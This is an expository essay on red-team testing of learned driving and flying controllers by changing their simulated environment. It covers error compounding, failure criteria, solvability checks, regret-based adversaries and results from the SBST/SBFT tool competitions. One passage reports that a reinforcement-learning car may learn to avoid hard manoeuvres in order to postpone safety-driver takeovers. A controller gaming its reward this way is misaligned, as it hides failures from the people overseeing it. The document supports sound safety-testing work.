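# Red-team testing of learned controllers by altering their environment, and what it can establish

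## Learned controllers and what it means to make one fail

A learned controller is a program that operates a vehicle, robot or other machine. Its builders train it from examples or by trial and error instead of writing its rules by hand. The trained function, which engineers also call a policy, takes in the machine's sensor readings and returns its next action. A decision is a single output, such as one steering angle. A run is one complete trial of the controller in one version of its surroundings.

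Before people rely on such a controller, they usually try to make it fail. The group of people or search program that does this is called a red team. In the tests discussed here, the red team leaves the controller unchanged and alters its surroundings, such as the bend in the road, the shape of an obstacle, the wind, or the car in the next lane. A crash shows that the controller can fail under those conditions, but the absence of crashes is harder to interpret, because a run contains thousands of decisions and the test normally checks only the outcome.

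### The control loop

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes DAVE-2, a network that their team at the chip company NVIDIA built to steer a car from camera images. It has about 250,000 adjustable parameters. It receives the picture from one forward-facing camera and returns one number, 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. An output of zero means straight ahead, a negative output means left, and a positive output means right. The network does this 30 times a second, or 108,000 times an hour.

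A controller's output affects its later input, unlike the output of a program that labels photographs. When a network steers a car, it receives a camera picture and returns a steering command, the car moves, and the next picture shows the road from the car's new position. A wrong command therefore changes every picture that follows.

There are two main ways to train such a network. The NVIDIA team used imitation learning, also called behaviour cloning, in which the network learns to copy people. Drivers covered a wide variety of roads for about 72 hours while the car recorded video and steering, and the training procedure adjusted the network until its commands came close to theirs. The other way is reinforcement learning, in which the network learns by trial and reward. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) put a small electric car on a 250-metre stretch of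 road with an untrained network driving and a safety driver on board. The reward was the distance the car covered before the safety driver took over. The researchers noted that a car rewarded this way may learn to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in Britain, because avoiding them also postpones the takeover.

Copying is still the dominant method for training networks that turn sensor data directly into driving plans, according to Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, 2026). Their own policies, which learned in a simulator where the same network drives every car, scored 38.5 on a simulated driving benchmark, against 38.1 for the best policy in the comparison that had learned from human trajectories. Developers also combine the methods. In *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), a round of reward-based training inside a learned simulator substantially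 lowered a driving network's collision rate in simulated tests.

### Why a small error grows or dies out

A competent driver stays near the middle of the lane, so nearly all the training pictures show the road from there. If the car drifts half a metre to the right, the network receives a picture unlike those it was trained on. Its next command is then more likely to be wrong, and the picture after that may be even less like the training pictures.

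Bojarski and colleagues warned that a network trained only on human driving would slowly drift off the road. They therefore added pictures that showed the car off-centre or at an angle, and paired each with the steering that would bring the car back within two seconds. The pictures came partly from two extra cameras and partly from computation. Pomerleau had already used this idea in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, turning each camera image into 14 shifted and rotated copies to teach recovery to ALVINN, a network that drove a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University.

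Ross and Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the damage from drift can grow with the square of the length of the run. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restate the argument in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Let ε be the probability that the controller picks a wrong action in the situations an expert driver meets, and let T be the number of steps in the run. At each step, the controller has a chance of about ε of entering an unfamiliar situation. Once it has, it may be wrong at every remaining step, and up to T steps may remain. The expected number of mistakes can therefore reach T²ε.

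Suppose a controller makes 30 decisions a second for half a minute, which is 900 steps, and ε is one in 10,000. If its mistakes didn't affect later steps, it would make 0.09 mistakes on average. The T²ε bound is 81. This is a worst case, but Ross and colleagues point to problems that behave this badly.

In most driving, mistakes do less harm because drivers can recover from them. Suppose each step of a run has a cost of at most 1, and let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost of the run if an expert takes over immediately afterwards. If ε is now measured in the situations that the controller itself gets into, the extra cost of the run is at most uTε. If a good driver could recover from any single mistake with at most five bad steps' worth of added cost, u is 5 and the bound in the example is 0.45. On a road beside a cliff, u may be as large as the number of steps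 left in the run.

So u depends on the surroundings as well as the size of the mistake. A red team that removes the hard shoulder from a road can turn a harmless wobble into a crash, even if the controller steers exactly as before.

Ross and colleagues saw both outcomes in a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A controller that copied a human player did not improve with more laps of human driving. The laps were all very similar and held almost no examples of recovering from mistakes. The researchers then let the controller drive, recorded how the human would steer in the places it reached, and retrained it on all the data gathered so far. After 15 rounds, the kart never fell off.

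Steering angles vary continuously, so a network almost never matches the driver exactly, and "the probability of a wrong action" stops being a useful measure. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors can then grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when the machine is stable, meaning that disturbances to it fade quickly without help. In their simulation of one such system, sending no commands eventually worked better than any of the learned policies. They showed that such systems exist and that a smooth, deterministic copy of the expert will fail on them, but not that ordinary roads are like this. They also proved that copying works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. The shifted pictures plausibly provide that spread for DAVE-2.

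Errors can also stay small for a long time. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) reports a policy that drove for hours in a simulator without collisions or human help, making 72,000 decisions an hour. The roads were empty, and the evidence is the author's own observation of the runs, without measurements. Any errors the policy made did not build up into a crash, but the runs don't show how many of its decisions were good.

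### Changing the sensor data and changing the world

A tester can interfere with the loop in two places. The first is between the world and the controller, where the tester can add noise to the camera image or alter a few pixels, so that the controller receives a false picture of an unchanged road. The second is the world itself, where the tester can bend the road more sharply, put an oddly shaped object on it, push the vehicle sideways, make it rain, or have another driver cut in. The camera still works properly in these cases, and the controller receives a true picture of the altered world.

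The red-team exercises discussed here are of the second sort, which alter the world, and any such alteration is called an environment change. Environment changes differ from tampering with the image in ways that matter for testing. An object on the road stays there, and the controller sees it from a new angle at every step. A gust or a patch of ice acts on the vehicle directly, whatever the camera shows. Other drivers may react to what the controller does. Some cases have features of both. Fog degrades the image, but it counts as an environment change because it is physically present and a human driver would have to cope with it too.

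Pomerleau found a good example by accident. He trained ALVINN on a poorly defined dirt road with a distinct ditch along its right side, and it drove that road well. When it drove the same road in the opposite direction, it swerved from side to side. The network had learned only weak detectors for the road and depended on the ditch, which was now on the left. The camera and the network had not changed, and the road was as drivable as before.

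### When a run counts as a failure

Before testing a controller, someone has to write a failure criterion, the rule that determines whether a run counts as a failure. NVIDIA tested DAVE-2 in a simulator that replays recorded video and shifts each frame to show what the camera would have seen if the network had been steering. When the simulated car strayed more than one metre from the centre of the lane, the simulator logged a human intervention and put the car back, so a car that weaved 90 centimetres to either side would pass.

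A rule about what must not happen needs a companion rule about what must happen, because a car could obey a rule against collisions by staying parked. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of each. The first is that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. The second is that a vehicle must come within 10 feet of its goal at some point in the next 100 seconds. Both rules apply to the machine's whole path, not to any single decision.

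The exercise also needs limits on what the red team can change, since any driver would hit a wall that suddenly appeared one metre ahead of a moving car. A change is admissible if the rules of the exercise allow it. Organisers differ considerably in how they set those rules and score the results.

### Three tasks for a tester

Corso and colleagues put this into compact notation. The red team picks a sequence of disturbances x = [x₁, x₂, …], one for each time step, such as a gust now and a braking car two seconds later. Engineers use data or expert judgement to build a probability model p(x) of how likely each sequence is in real use. With the controller and the rest of the simulator held fixed, the disturbances determine the run s = f(x), which is the list of states that the vehicle and its surroundings pass through. The failure criterion is a property ψ that a good run has, and a run fails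 if it lacks that property, written f(x) ∉ ψ.

Their survey separates three tasks:

1. Falsification: find any x for which f(x) ∉ ψ.
2. Most-likely failure analysis: among all the x that cause a failure, find the one with the highest p(x).
3. Failure probability estimation: compute P_fail, the probability that a run fails when nature draws x according to p(x).

Falsification needs only a set of admissible changes and a way to search it, not probabilities. The search can be enormous; for example, choosing one of three wind strengths in each of 20 seconds gives about 3.5 billion sequences. Corso and colleagues treat the controller as a black box, which means the tester runs it without analyzing its internal workings. They recommend this for large networks because methods that prove the absence of failures rarely scale to that size.

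The three tasks can give very different impressions of how often a controller fails. Suppose a million different wind sequences each crash a drone, and each has a probability of one in a billion. Falsification returns one of them. The most likely failure has a probability of only one in a billion, even though the sequences together crash the drone once in a thousand flights. Only the third task yields a failure rate, and it needs both a trustworthy p(x) and special estimators for rare events. Robustness, meaning continued success under a stated set of environment changes, is a separate property. A controller can lack it and still have a low failure rate if the changes that break it are rare.

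### The hope behind red teaming

Most red-team exercises are falsification, and many end without finding a failure. Paul Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) describes what one might hope to conclude from that. It concerns events so bad that they must not happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. In principle, one could prevent them by testing the controller in every possible environment before each real episode, adding any catastrophe to the training data as something to avoid, and starting again. This is impractical because the number of environments is exponentially large.

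Christiano's substitute, discussed further in his companion essay "Red teams", is an adversary that acts as the environment and earns a reward for each catastrophe it provokes. The controller and the adversary play a fixed number of games. If the adversary wins one, the controller trains on that game and the games begin again. If it wins none, the controller is deployed. The hope is that the adversary is skilled enough that if it can't provoke a catastrophe, the real environment can't either. Christiano wrote that the approach has serious problems and that he did not think it could work on its own.

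Christiano's scheme also depends on a judge who decides which catastrophes count. A catastrophe should count only if the controller made a terrible decision in a situation it could fairly be expected to handle. A commenter on the essay pointed out that Christiano assumes some policy avoids catastrophe whatever nature does, and that this assumption fails if nature may do anything and the judge looks only at outcomes.

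Corso and colleagues hold a milder version of the same hope. They say that when a search finds no failures, confidence in the system's safety increases with further sampling, but they do not say by how much. An article on the same methods from the Stanford AI Lab listed as an unsolved problem how sure we can be that a system is safe when no failure has been found. The answer presumably depends on how well the red team searched and on whether the changes it could make resemble what the controller will meet in use. Competitions, live exercises and accident records provide evidence on both points.

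## How a red-team exercise is set up and scored

Whether a controller passes a red-team exercise depends on the rules of the exercise as well as on the controller. Corso and colleagues treat the red team's task as an optimisation problem. With the rules written in, it reads:

minimise c(x) over all x in A

Here x is the sequence of disturbances, A is the admissible set, and c(x) is a score for how safely the controller came through the run. The run fails if the score is below a threshold ε that the organisers choose. In collision tests, the score is often the smallest distance between the two vehicles. A graded score helps the search because the red team can tell a near miss from a comfortable pass and then try disturbances similar to those that produced the near miss.

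### A lane-keeping example

Suppose a car must stay within one metre of the centre of its lane. Once a second, the controller halves the car's distance from the centre, and then a gust pushes the car sideways by up to G metres. The red team chooses the gusts. Its best plan is to push the same way every time, so that the distance grows from G to 1.5G to 1.75G and approaches 2G.

The controller fails if the car goes more than one metre from the centre. If the maximum gust G is 0.4 metres, the car stays within 0.8 metres, and the controller passes however long the red team searches. If the organisers allow gusts of up to 0.6 metres, the car is 0.6, 0.9 and then 1.05 metres out, and the controller fails in the third second. If they instead keep the gusts at 0.4 metres and tighten the limit to 0.7 metres, the controller fails in the fourth second, at 0.75 metres. The length of the run also matters.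 With the stronger gusts and the one-metre limit, a two-second run would end at 0.9 metres and the controller would pass. The controller responds to a given offset in the same way in all of these tests.

### What the red team may change and what it knows

A pass is evidence only about the kinds of change that the rules allow. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) used language models to direct two cars around a tested car on a simulated highway. Each run lasted up to a minute and was divided into six segments. For each segment, the models gave each car a target speed and one of eight positions around the tested car. The positions alone allow 8¹², or about 69 billion, sequences. Even so, the tests included no junctions or bad weather, so a pass would have been no evidence of how the tested car handles either.

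The rules also determine whether the red team must choose its changes before the run or can react to the controller during it. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on two learned driving controllers, with one opponent car on a two-lane highway. An opponent that chose its moves during the run caused more valid failures (collisions the researchers considered fair) than one that followed a preset sequence. The researchers then replayed the successful moves from other starting positions and speeds, and found 60–70% more valid failures for the same total budget. A controller that copes with scripted traffic may therefore still crash in traffic that responds to it.

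A pass counts for more if the red team knew the controller's internal workings and still found no failures. But a team that has never seen the controller can still make good guesses. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) points out that testers can get hints from the task itself. For example, a game gets harder with more obstacles, and a control problem gets harder when the machine starts further from its stable position. In *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a description of a controller and asked it for 10,000 setups in which the controller would probably fail. This method generally found more failures than evenly spread sampling did, but in a narrower range of setups.

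### How long it searches and what counts as a failure

Even a large budget may cover very little of the admissible set. Each search by Ghazal and colleagues could try at most 450 of those 69 billion sequences. If failures made up one-thousandth of an admissible set, 450 random trials would miss all of them 64% of the time. A guided search should do better, but how much better depends on how well the score leads it towards the failures.

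Budgets in hours are hard to compare because search tools differ in speed. *SimFusion* (2026) describes a method that combines a detailed simulator with one that takes less compute. This method took 62 seconds on average per validated failure, compared with 99 seconds for a method that trains a statistical substitute for the simulator.

The choice of failure criterion can change the count even more. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) reports that the car broke at least one rule in 169 of 1,000 simulated drives by DriveFuzz, an automatic testing tool. The tool recorded 150 red-light violations, 76 departures from the lane, 23 collisions and 10 cases of a car getting stuck, with some drives in more than one group. If only collisions had counted as failures, there would have been at most 23. The researchers also checked the 169 cases by hand, found 13 whose labels did not match the tool's records, and marked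 another 19 as uncertain.

A controller can also meet the criterion by accident. Mehta and colleagues tested a network that steers an aircraft away from an intruder, along with deliberately damaged versions of it. The original failed in about 263 of nearly 10,000 setups. A version that received no information about the distance to the intruder failed in 120, and a version that also had a faulty reward function failed in 96. The damaged controllers flew faster and covered more distance, which happened to keep them clear of the intruder.

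### Secret setups and repairs between rounds

If the blue team knows the final setup in advance, it can train the controller on that setup, and a pass then shows little about how the controller would do on others. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained controllers to find their way through computer-generated layouts, then tested them on layouts left out of training. Controllers trained on randomly placed walls did well on the easy new layouts but never solved the two hardest, a labyrinth and a maze. Controllers trained with the researchers' own method solved the labyrinth in 40% of trials and the maze in 18%. A test on familiar or easy layouts would have hidden most of that difference.

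Some exercises let the blue team repair the controller between rounds, as in Christiano's scheme, where the controller trains on every game it loses. Such repairs can help a great deal, as *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) found for wind farms, although its red team falsified sensor readings instead of changing the wind. A controller trained in alternating rounds against its adversaries produced 8% more power than the baseline in its worst case, while two controllers trained in other ways lost 32% and 39% in theirs. These worst cases cover only the adversaries built for the study, and a new one might do more damage.

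After a repair, the blue team can't assume that the controller would still pass the tests it passed before, because retraining can change a network's response to any situation. It may also be unclear what the controller learned from the retraining. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, retrained a driving planner on generated emergencies, each paired with an example of a safe response. The planner failed less often afterwards. The size of the gain depended on the following distance in the example responses, not on the method that generated the emergencies, so the planner may have learned mainly to keep its distance.

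### Failures that no controller could have avoided

A red team that aims only for the lowest possible score can easily get it by making the task impossible. When Dennis and colleagues rewarded an adversary for lowering the controller's reward, it built mazes with no route to the goal. In another experiment, the adversary applied forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. The researchers first limited these forces to a fraction of the robot's own strength, then gradually raised the limit. Once they removed it, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

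If an altered environment makes a task impossible to complete safely, every controller will fail, so the failure gives no information about the one being tested. Mehta and colleagues separate these failures from real faults by giving the same task to an independent planner, which searches for any sequence of actions that reaches the goal safely. The fault lies with the controller if the planner finds one, and with the setup if the planner shows that none exists.

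In one test, a controller had to cross a grid without stepping on lava. It failed in about 6,815 of 10,000 setups, a raw failure rate of 68%. A planner found that every setup where it failed was impossible to solve, so none of the failures were errors by the controller.

The method works only if the planner can finish its search. In the video game Flappy Bird, the planner ran out of time on about 7,700 of 10,000 setups. It also can't handle simulators in which the same actions sometimes lead to different results, which left nearly 7,900 failures of a simulated two-legged walker unexplained.

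The share of scenarios in which a collision is unavoidable varies between exercises, so organisers need to check it in their own setups. *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) reports excluding 141 of 3,730 simulated runs for this reason. In *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), an ideal driver could have avoided more than 90% of the generated accidents by acting about two seconds before impact.

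#### Limits on plausibility

One remedy is to restrict the admissible set to changes that could plausibly happen. *KG-ASG* (2026) describes a generator that may not drive its cars off the road or accelerate them abnormally, and that may let only one of them hit the tested car. Humeniuk and colleagues discard a collision if the opponent cut in or braked too close to the tested car. When both cars are in the same lane, the minimum distance is

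d = (v_f² − v_l²)/(2a) + v_f τ + 5 metres

where v_f and v_l are the speeds of the following and leading cars, a is their maximum braking of 5 m/s², and τ is the follower's reaction time. The researchers set τ to 0.2 seconds because automated systems react quickly. If both cars travel at 25 m/s, or 90 km/h, the minimum is 10 metres. With a reaction time of one second it would be 30 metres. A crash after a cut-in at 20 metres therefore counts against the controller under the first value and not under the second.

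Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, object that plausible behavior isn't enough, because another driver may behave reasonably and still leave the tested car with no safe response. They also warn that a controller trained on such situations can become too cautious in normal traffic.

#### A reference controller that must succeed

Mei and colleagues instead require that at least one controller could have passed. In the notation used here, the red team's problem becomes:

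minimise c_π(x) over all x in A, subject to c_π′(x) ≥ ε for some controller π′

where π is the controller under test. Nobody can try every possible π′, so the researchers run a single expert driver, a hand-written program with perfect information about the other cars, including their future movements. If the expert finishes most of the route without a collision, the situation counts as solvable.

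An expert with perfect information can pass a test that is unfair to a controller without foresight. In the lane-keeping example, suppose a gust pushes the car 1.2 metres to the right. An expert who knows it is coming can move 0.3 metres to the left beforehand, end up 0.9 metres from the centre and pass. A controller without foresight has no reason to move left, since the red team could just as well have chosen a gust from the other side. Zeng and colleagues therefore keep the reference car on its original course until the attack has become visible and a reaction delay has passed. If the reference car can still avoid the collision from there, the tested planner had a fair chance.

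Regulators use a human driver as the reference, so testers can excuse a crash that a faster-reacting machine would have avoided. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) examines UN Regulation 157, which since 2021 has required automated lane-keeping systems not to cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". A collision counts as preventable if a simulated skilled and attentive human driver would avoid it. The result depends on the tester's driver model and on how the tester describes the traffic situation in numbers. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) replaces the yes-or-no answer with the probability that such a driver would avoid the crash. In June 2026, UN News reported on a new global regulation that requires automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver.

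The result also depends on when the reference takes over. Ghazal and colleagues call a collision avoidable if, at some point in the two seconds before it, the car had either five metres of free space beside it or enough room ahead to stop. With the tested car's target speed at 60 mph, 39.8% of the collisions their method found were avoidable. When they lowered the target speed by 20% and repeated the search, 80.3% were. Under their rule, stopping takes about 57 metres from 60 mph and about 37 from 48 mph. The researchers set the speed in this experiment, but many controllers choose their own. If such a controller drives too fast, many of its crashes will count as unavoidable under the rule, even though the bad decision came more than two seconds before the crash.

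### Scoring by the gap to a better controller

Instead of filtering out impossible tasks, organisers can use a score that gives the red team nothing for them. Dennis and colleagues did this in 2020 with a training method called PAIRED. It adds a second learning controller, the antagonist, which attempts the same tasks as the controller in training. The adversary's reward is the regret:

regret = antagonist's reward − controller's reward

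If a maze has no exit, both controllers get no reward, so the regret is zero. The adversary gets the most reward from tasks that the antagonist can solve and the controller can't. In the experiments, the mazes it built became harder as the two controllers improved, but they remained solvable.

The choice of reward matters. For the lane-keeping car, the table compares the tested controller with the best possible one, which removes the whole offset every second but can't foresee gusts.

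| Largest gust | Worst offset, tested controller | Worst offset, best controller | Result with a one-metre limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m | 0.8 m | 0.4 m | Both pass |
| 0.6 m | 1.2 m | 0.6 m | Only the best controller passes |
| 1.2 m | 2.4 m | 1.2 m | Both fail |

If a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, the regrets in the three rows are 0, 1 and 0, and the red team chooses the middle row. If the reward is the distance to spare in metres, the regrets are 0.4, 0.6 and 1.2, and the red team goes back to choosing gusts in which no controller can pass. Dennis and colleagues proved that if some controller can succeed wherever success is possible, minimising the worst regret produces one that does. Their proof assumes that any success differs from any failure by more than successes differ from each other or failures differ from each other, which is not true of the reward in metres.

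PAIRED can also miss weaknesses that both controllers share. It uses the antagonist as a stand-in for the best possible controller, so if both have the same weakness, the regret is zero and the adversary gets no reward for environments that expose it.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the stronger successors dropped the learned adversary. PLR generates tasks at random, stores those with high estimated regret and trains the controller on them again. ACCEL also makes small changes to the stored tasks. A third method, Sampling for Learnability, scores each task by p(1 − p) instead of regret, where p is the controller's success rate. This score is highest, at 0.25, when the controller succeeds half the time. One reason to look beyond regret, given in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised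 Environment Design* (2024), is that some of it can be impossible to remove, so a controller keeps practising tasks on which it can't improve.

All of these scores are designed for training, and they can mislead a tester. A task that the controller never solves has a p of zero and scores zero. Mead and colleagues' method also gives such tasks a score of zero, because it can't distinguish them from impossible ones. But a red team should report solvable tasks that the controller always fails, so a tester needs separate evidence that a task can be solved.

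### What the red team has a reason to look for

Counting failures is the simplest way to score a red team, but it rewards finding the same failure repeatedly. In the aircraft test, Mehta and colleagues compared their tool with two others, which reported 183 and 268 failures, of which only 9 and 17 were distinct. Their own tool reported about 54, all distinct, but would have ranked last by total count. Search tools that start from known failures can also reproduce them. *DreamTest* (2026) therefore counts only new failures and gives every method the same 50 tests.

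In Ghazal and colleagues' comparison of three tools, which tool did best depended on the measure. Their own tool caused a collision in 91% of its runs, compared with 79% for a rival called PAFOT. But PAFOT caused more collisions per hour of simulated driving, 179 to 136. The researchers suspect that in a few of its searches PAFOT learned to place a car right beside the tested one, which produces a quick crash and then another.

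Scoring by variety removes the reward for repetition, but it requires a definition of when two failures are the same. Ghazal and colleagues treat two crashes as different if the instructions to the surrounding cars differ in any position or 10-mph speed band, and they count about 404 different failures per search. Humeniuk and colleagues group crashes by the order of events, such as a cut-in followed by braking, which reduces roughly 200 unique failures per controller to about 12 types. The two papers' counts can't be compared because their definitions differ. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) also uses entropy to measure how evenly the failures are spread across types. If a red team finds 100 failures of four types, the entropy is 2 bits when each type has 25 and only 0.24 bits when one type has 97.

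Some scoring rules encourage the red team to set unfair tests. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) describes a reward that is larger for earlier collisions, on the grounds that they are more critical and harder to avoid. Unless the exercise also checks that the scenario is solvable, the red team scores best by causing a collision that no controller could avoid.

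The score can also account for how likely a disturbance is. Corso and colleagues describe a version in which the red team minimises c(x) − λp(x), where λ sets how strongly the search favours probable disturbances. In the lane-keeping example, three gusts of 0.6 metres in a row push the car over the one-metre limit, and so do four gusts of 0.55 metres. A red team that scores by count can report either sequence, but one that scores by likelihood has to find out which is more common on the road where the car will drive.

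## Competitions in simulation to break a driving or flying system

Since 2021, researchers in software testing have held yearly contests in which programs compete to make a simulated vehicle fail. Within a contest, every program attacks the same controller under the same rules, so differences in how many failures they find come from how they search. The contests rank these red teams but have no blue team to repair the controller between rounds.

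### Rules of the road contests

The Search-Based Software Testing workshop (SBST), later renamed Search-Based and Fuzz Testing (SBFT), began its competitions of this kind with cars. *SBST Tool Competition 2021* (Panichella, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) describes the first one. A competing program draws a road, the driving simulator BeamNG.tech builds it, and the car has to drive from one end to the other without leaving its lane. The program may change only the shape of the road. The ground is always flat, the weather sunny, and the road two lanes wide with grass on either side.

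To draw a road, the program lists points on a map 200 metres square, and the contest software joins them with a smooth curve. A road is valid if it does not cross itself, has no overly sharp turns and lies entirely within the map. The last rule applies to the whole curve, which can leave the map between two points that are on it. The rule against sharp turns is a partial check that the task is solvable, since it excludes bends that a car could not take without entering the opposite lane. The software rejects invalid roads without simulating them, so they never count as failures.

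A run fails when the share of the car's area outside the lane exceeds a limit called the out-of-bounds tolerance. A two-metre-wide car driving parallel to the lane can be up to 20 centimetres over the line with a tolerance of 0.1, and up to 1.7 metres over with a tolerance of 0.85.

The first contest tested only BeamNG.AI, the rule-based driver that comes with the simulator. It is given the shape of the whole road in advance and drives as close to the speed limit as it can while staying in its lane. *SBST Tool Competition 2022* (Gambi, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2022) reports the addition of a learned driver, Dave-2, which the organisers modelled on NVIDIA's DAVE-2 but trained in the simulator. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues, 2023) explains that the training data came from a script that made BeamNG.AI drive along the centre of the lane while the software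 recorded pictures and steering angles. The organisers discarded examples in which the car had left the lane. The paper describes no equivalent of NVIDIA's shifted pictures, so the contest's Dave-2 may drift more easily than the original, and its results do not carry over to NVIDIA's car.

In 2023 and 2024, each program had three hours per run to generate roads and simulate drives on them. Competitors could practise against both drivers beforehand, but the organisers kept the final settings secret. The organisers ran each program several times because the programs make random choices and their results can vary widely. In 2021, a program called GABExploit found more than 120 failures in some runs and none in others, so a tester who ran it only once could have missed the weakness.

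### One learned driver, three red teams

*SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Biagiola and Klikovits, 2024) compared three road-generating programs. CRAG works through broad combinations of road features, then samples particular roads within each combination. AmbieGenVAE uses a neural network trained on valid roads to compress a road into a short list of numbers, then varies those numbers with an evolutionary search. OptAngle builds a road from segments of fixed length and searches over the angles between them. The organisers ran each program six times against each driver, and the table shows averages per run.

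| Program | Roads, Dave-2 | Failures, Dave-2 | Roads, BeamNG.AI | Failures, BeamNG.AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 204.2 | 16.8 | 311.8 | 41.2 |
| AmbieGenVAE | 231.5 | 2.3 | 342.8 | 48.8 |
| OptAngle | 242.5 | 3.0 | 366.3 | 167.2 |

All three programs tested the same Dave-2, with the same speed limit, tolerance and time budget. CRAG found more than five times as many failures as either of the others, although it tried fewer roads. About one in 12 of its roads made Dave-2 fail, compared with one in 81 for OptAngle and one in 100 for AmbieGenVAE.

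The failure count therefore depends on the search program as well as the driving system. If only AmbieGenVAE and OptAngle had entered, Dave-2 would have looked far safer, with two or three failures in three hours of attack. A better program might also find more failures than CRAG's 16.8. None of these ratios measures how often Dave-2 would fail on ordinary roads.

A program's record against one driver also poorly predicts its record against another. Of the competing programs, CRAG found the most failures in Dave-2 and the fewest in BeamNG.AI. A developer who chose OptAngle because it had made BeamNG.AI fail 167 times a run would have missed most of the failures that CRAG found in Dave-2.

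### Scoring variety with a feature map

To score the variety of failures, the organisers introduced a feature map in 2022. It is a grid that places similar failures in the same cell or in neighbouring ones. By 2023 it had four dimensions:

- how many compass directions the road covers
- how sharp its tightest bend is
- how much the car's steering angle varies
- the car's average position in the lane

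Each dimension has 10 intervals, which makes 10,000 cells. The software measures these features only in the 30 metres before and after the point where the car left the lane, so a long, easy approach to that point can't make two similar failures look different.

The score for one run is

relative coverage = cells reached in this run / cells reached by any program in any run

The denominator includes only failures that some contestant found, so even a program that scored 1 might not have found every kind of failure. The best average score in 2024 was CRAG's 0.14 against Dave-2, so a typical run by the winning program missed about 86% of the cells that the contestants collectively reached.

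That year the organisers also sorted the failures into groups by similarity and counted how many groups each run reached. This second measure gave a very different result for Dave-2, where CRAG reached 96% of the groups. The groups are much broader than the cells, so a run can reach nearly all of them and still leave most of the map empty. Whether CRAG explored Dave-2's failures thoroughly therefore depends on how finely the tester divides them. OptAngle found many failures against BeamNG.AI, but they were the least varied of the three programs' on both measures and reached only 15% of the groups.

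The variety of failures decided the final ranking in both 2023 and 2024. In 2022, variety counted for 60% of the score, while speed in generating roads and the validity of those roads counted for 20% each. Under that formula, EvoMBT's variety score against Dave-2 rounded to zero, but it scored 0.200 overall because all its roads were valid. AdaFrenetic's failures were slightly more varied, but most of its roads were invalid, and it scored 0.044.

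### Comparing 2023 with 2024

CRAG also won in 2023, with a final score of 0.222, ahead of RIGAA with 0.151 and WOGAN with 0.070. Against Dave-2, CRAG found 6.0 failures a run in about 134 roads, while WOGAN found 0.4 in about 530. Nearly half of WOGAN's roads were invalid, but it still had about 278 valid roads to CRAG's 129, so the invalid roads do not explain the difference.

Biagiola and colleagues ran each program five times against Dave-2, so WOGAN's average of 0.4 failures per run means two failures in total, and at least three of its runs found none. Someone who saw only one of those runs without failures would have thought Dave-2 had passed a three-hour search.

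CRAG's failure count rose from 6.0 to 16.8 the following year. Biagiola and Klikovits say they reused the 2023 setup, and the speed limit, tolerance, time budget and simulator version all match, but they do not say whether they reused the trained network. CRAG's developers had improved their program, and the organisers ran the Dave-2 tests on a different computer. CRAG also tested 70 more roads per run, but that can't account for the whole rise, because the share of its roads that caused a failure also rose, from 4.5% to 8.2%. The rest may be due to the better search or to a retrained network.

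### Why the counts do not rank the two drivers

In 2024, the programs found between 41 and 167 failures a run in BeamNG.AI and between 2 and 17 in Dave-2, the learned driver. The two were tested under different conditions, so these counts do not show that Dave-2 was safer. Dave-2 drove at up to 25 km/h with a tolerance of 0.1, while BeamNG.AI drove at up to 70 km/h with a tolerance of 0.85. A slower car is harder to force out of its lane, and Gambi and colleagues explain that they gave Dave-2 the stricter tolerance to compensate, but there is no reason to expect the two adjustments to cancel out exactly. BeamNG.AI was also given the whole road in advance, while Dave-2 had only its camera. To compare them, the organisers would at least have to run both at the same speed and tolerance.

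By 2026, the task in the car contest had changed to putting existing road tests in an order that exposes failures early (Aryan, Birchler and colleagues, *SBFT Tool Competition 2026*). The tests came from a collection of 32,580 roads generated by three earlier contestants' programs. The only entrant, ITEP4SDC, reached its first failure after an average of 55 seconds of simulated driving, compared with 146 seconds for a random order. The 55-second average covers only the 5,941 cases in which ITEP4SDC produced an order, and it failed to produce one in another 35,659. Even a reliable program of this kind would only save simulation time, because reordering stored tests can't expose a failure that none of them triggers.

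### Drone contests against a hand-written planner

The drone contests, which began in 2024, test the PX4-Avoidance module of PX4, an open-source autopilot. The module uses camera images to steer a drone around obstacles. Its planner compares possible paths using rules that engineers wrote by hand, including a cost function that assigns each path a penalty.

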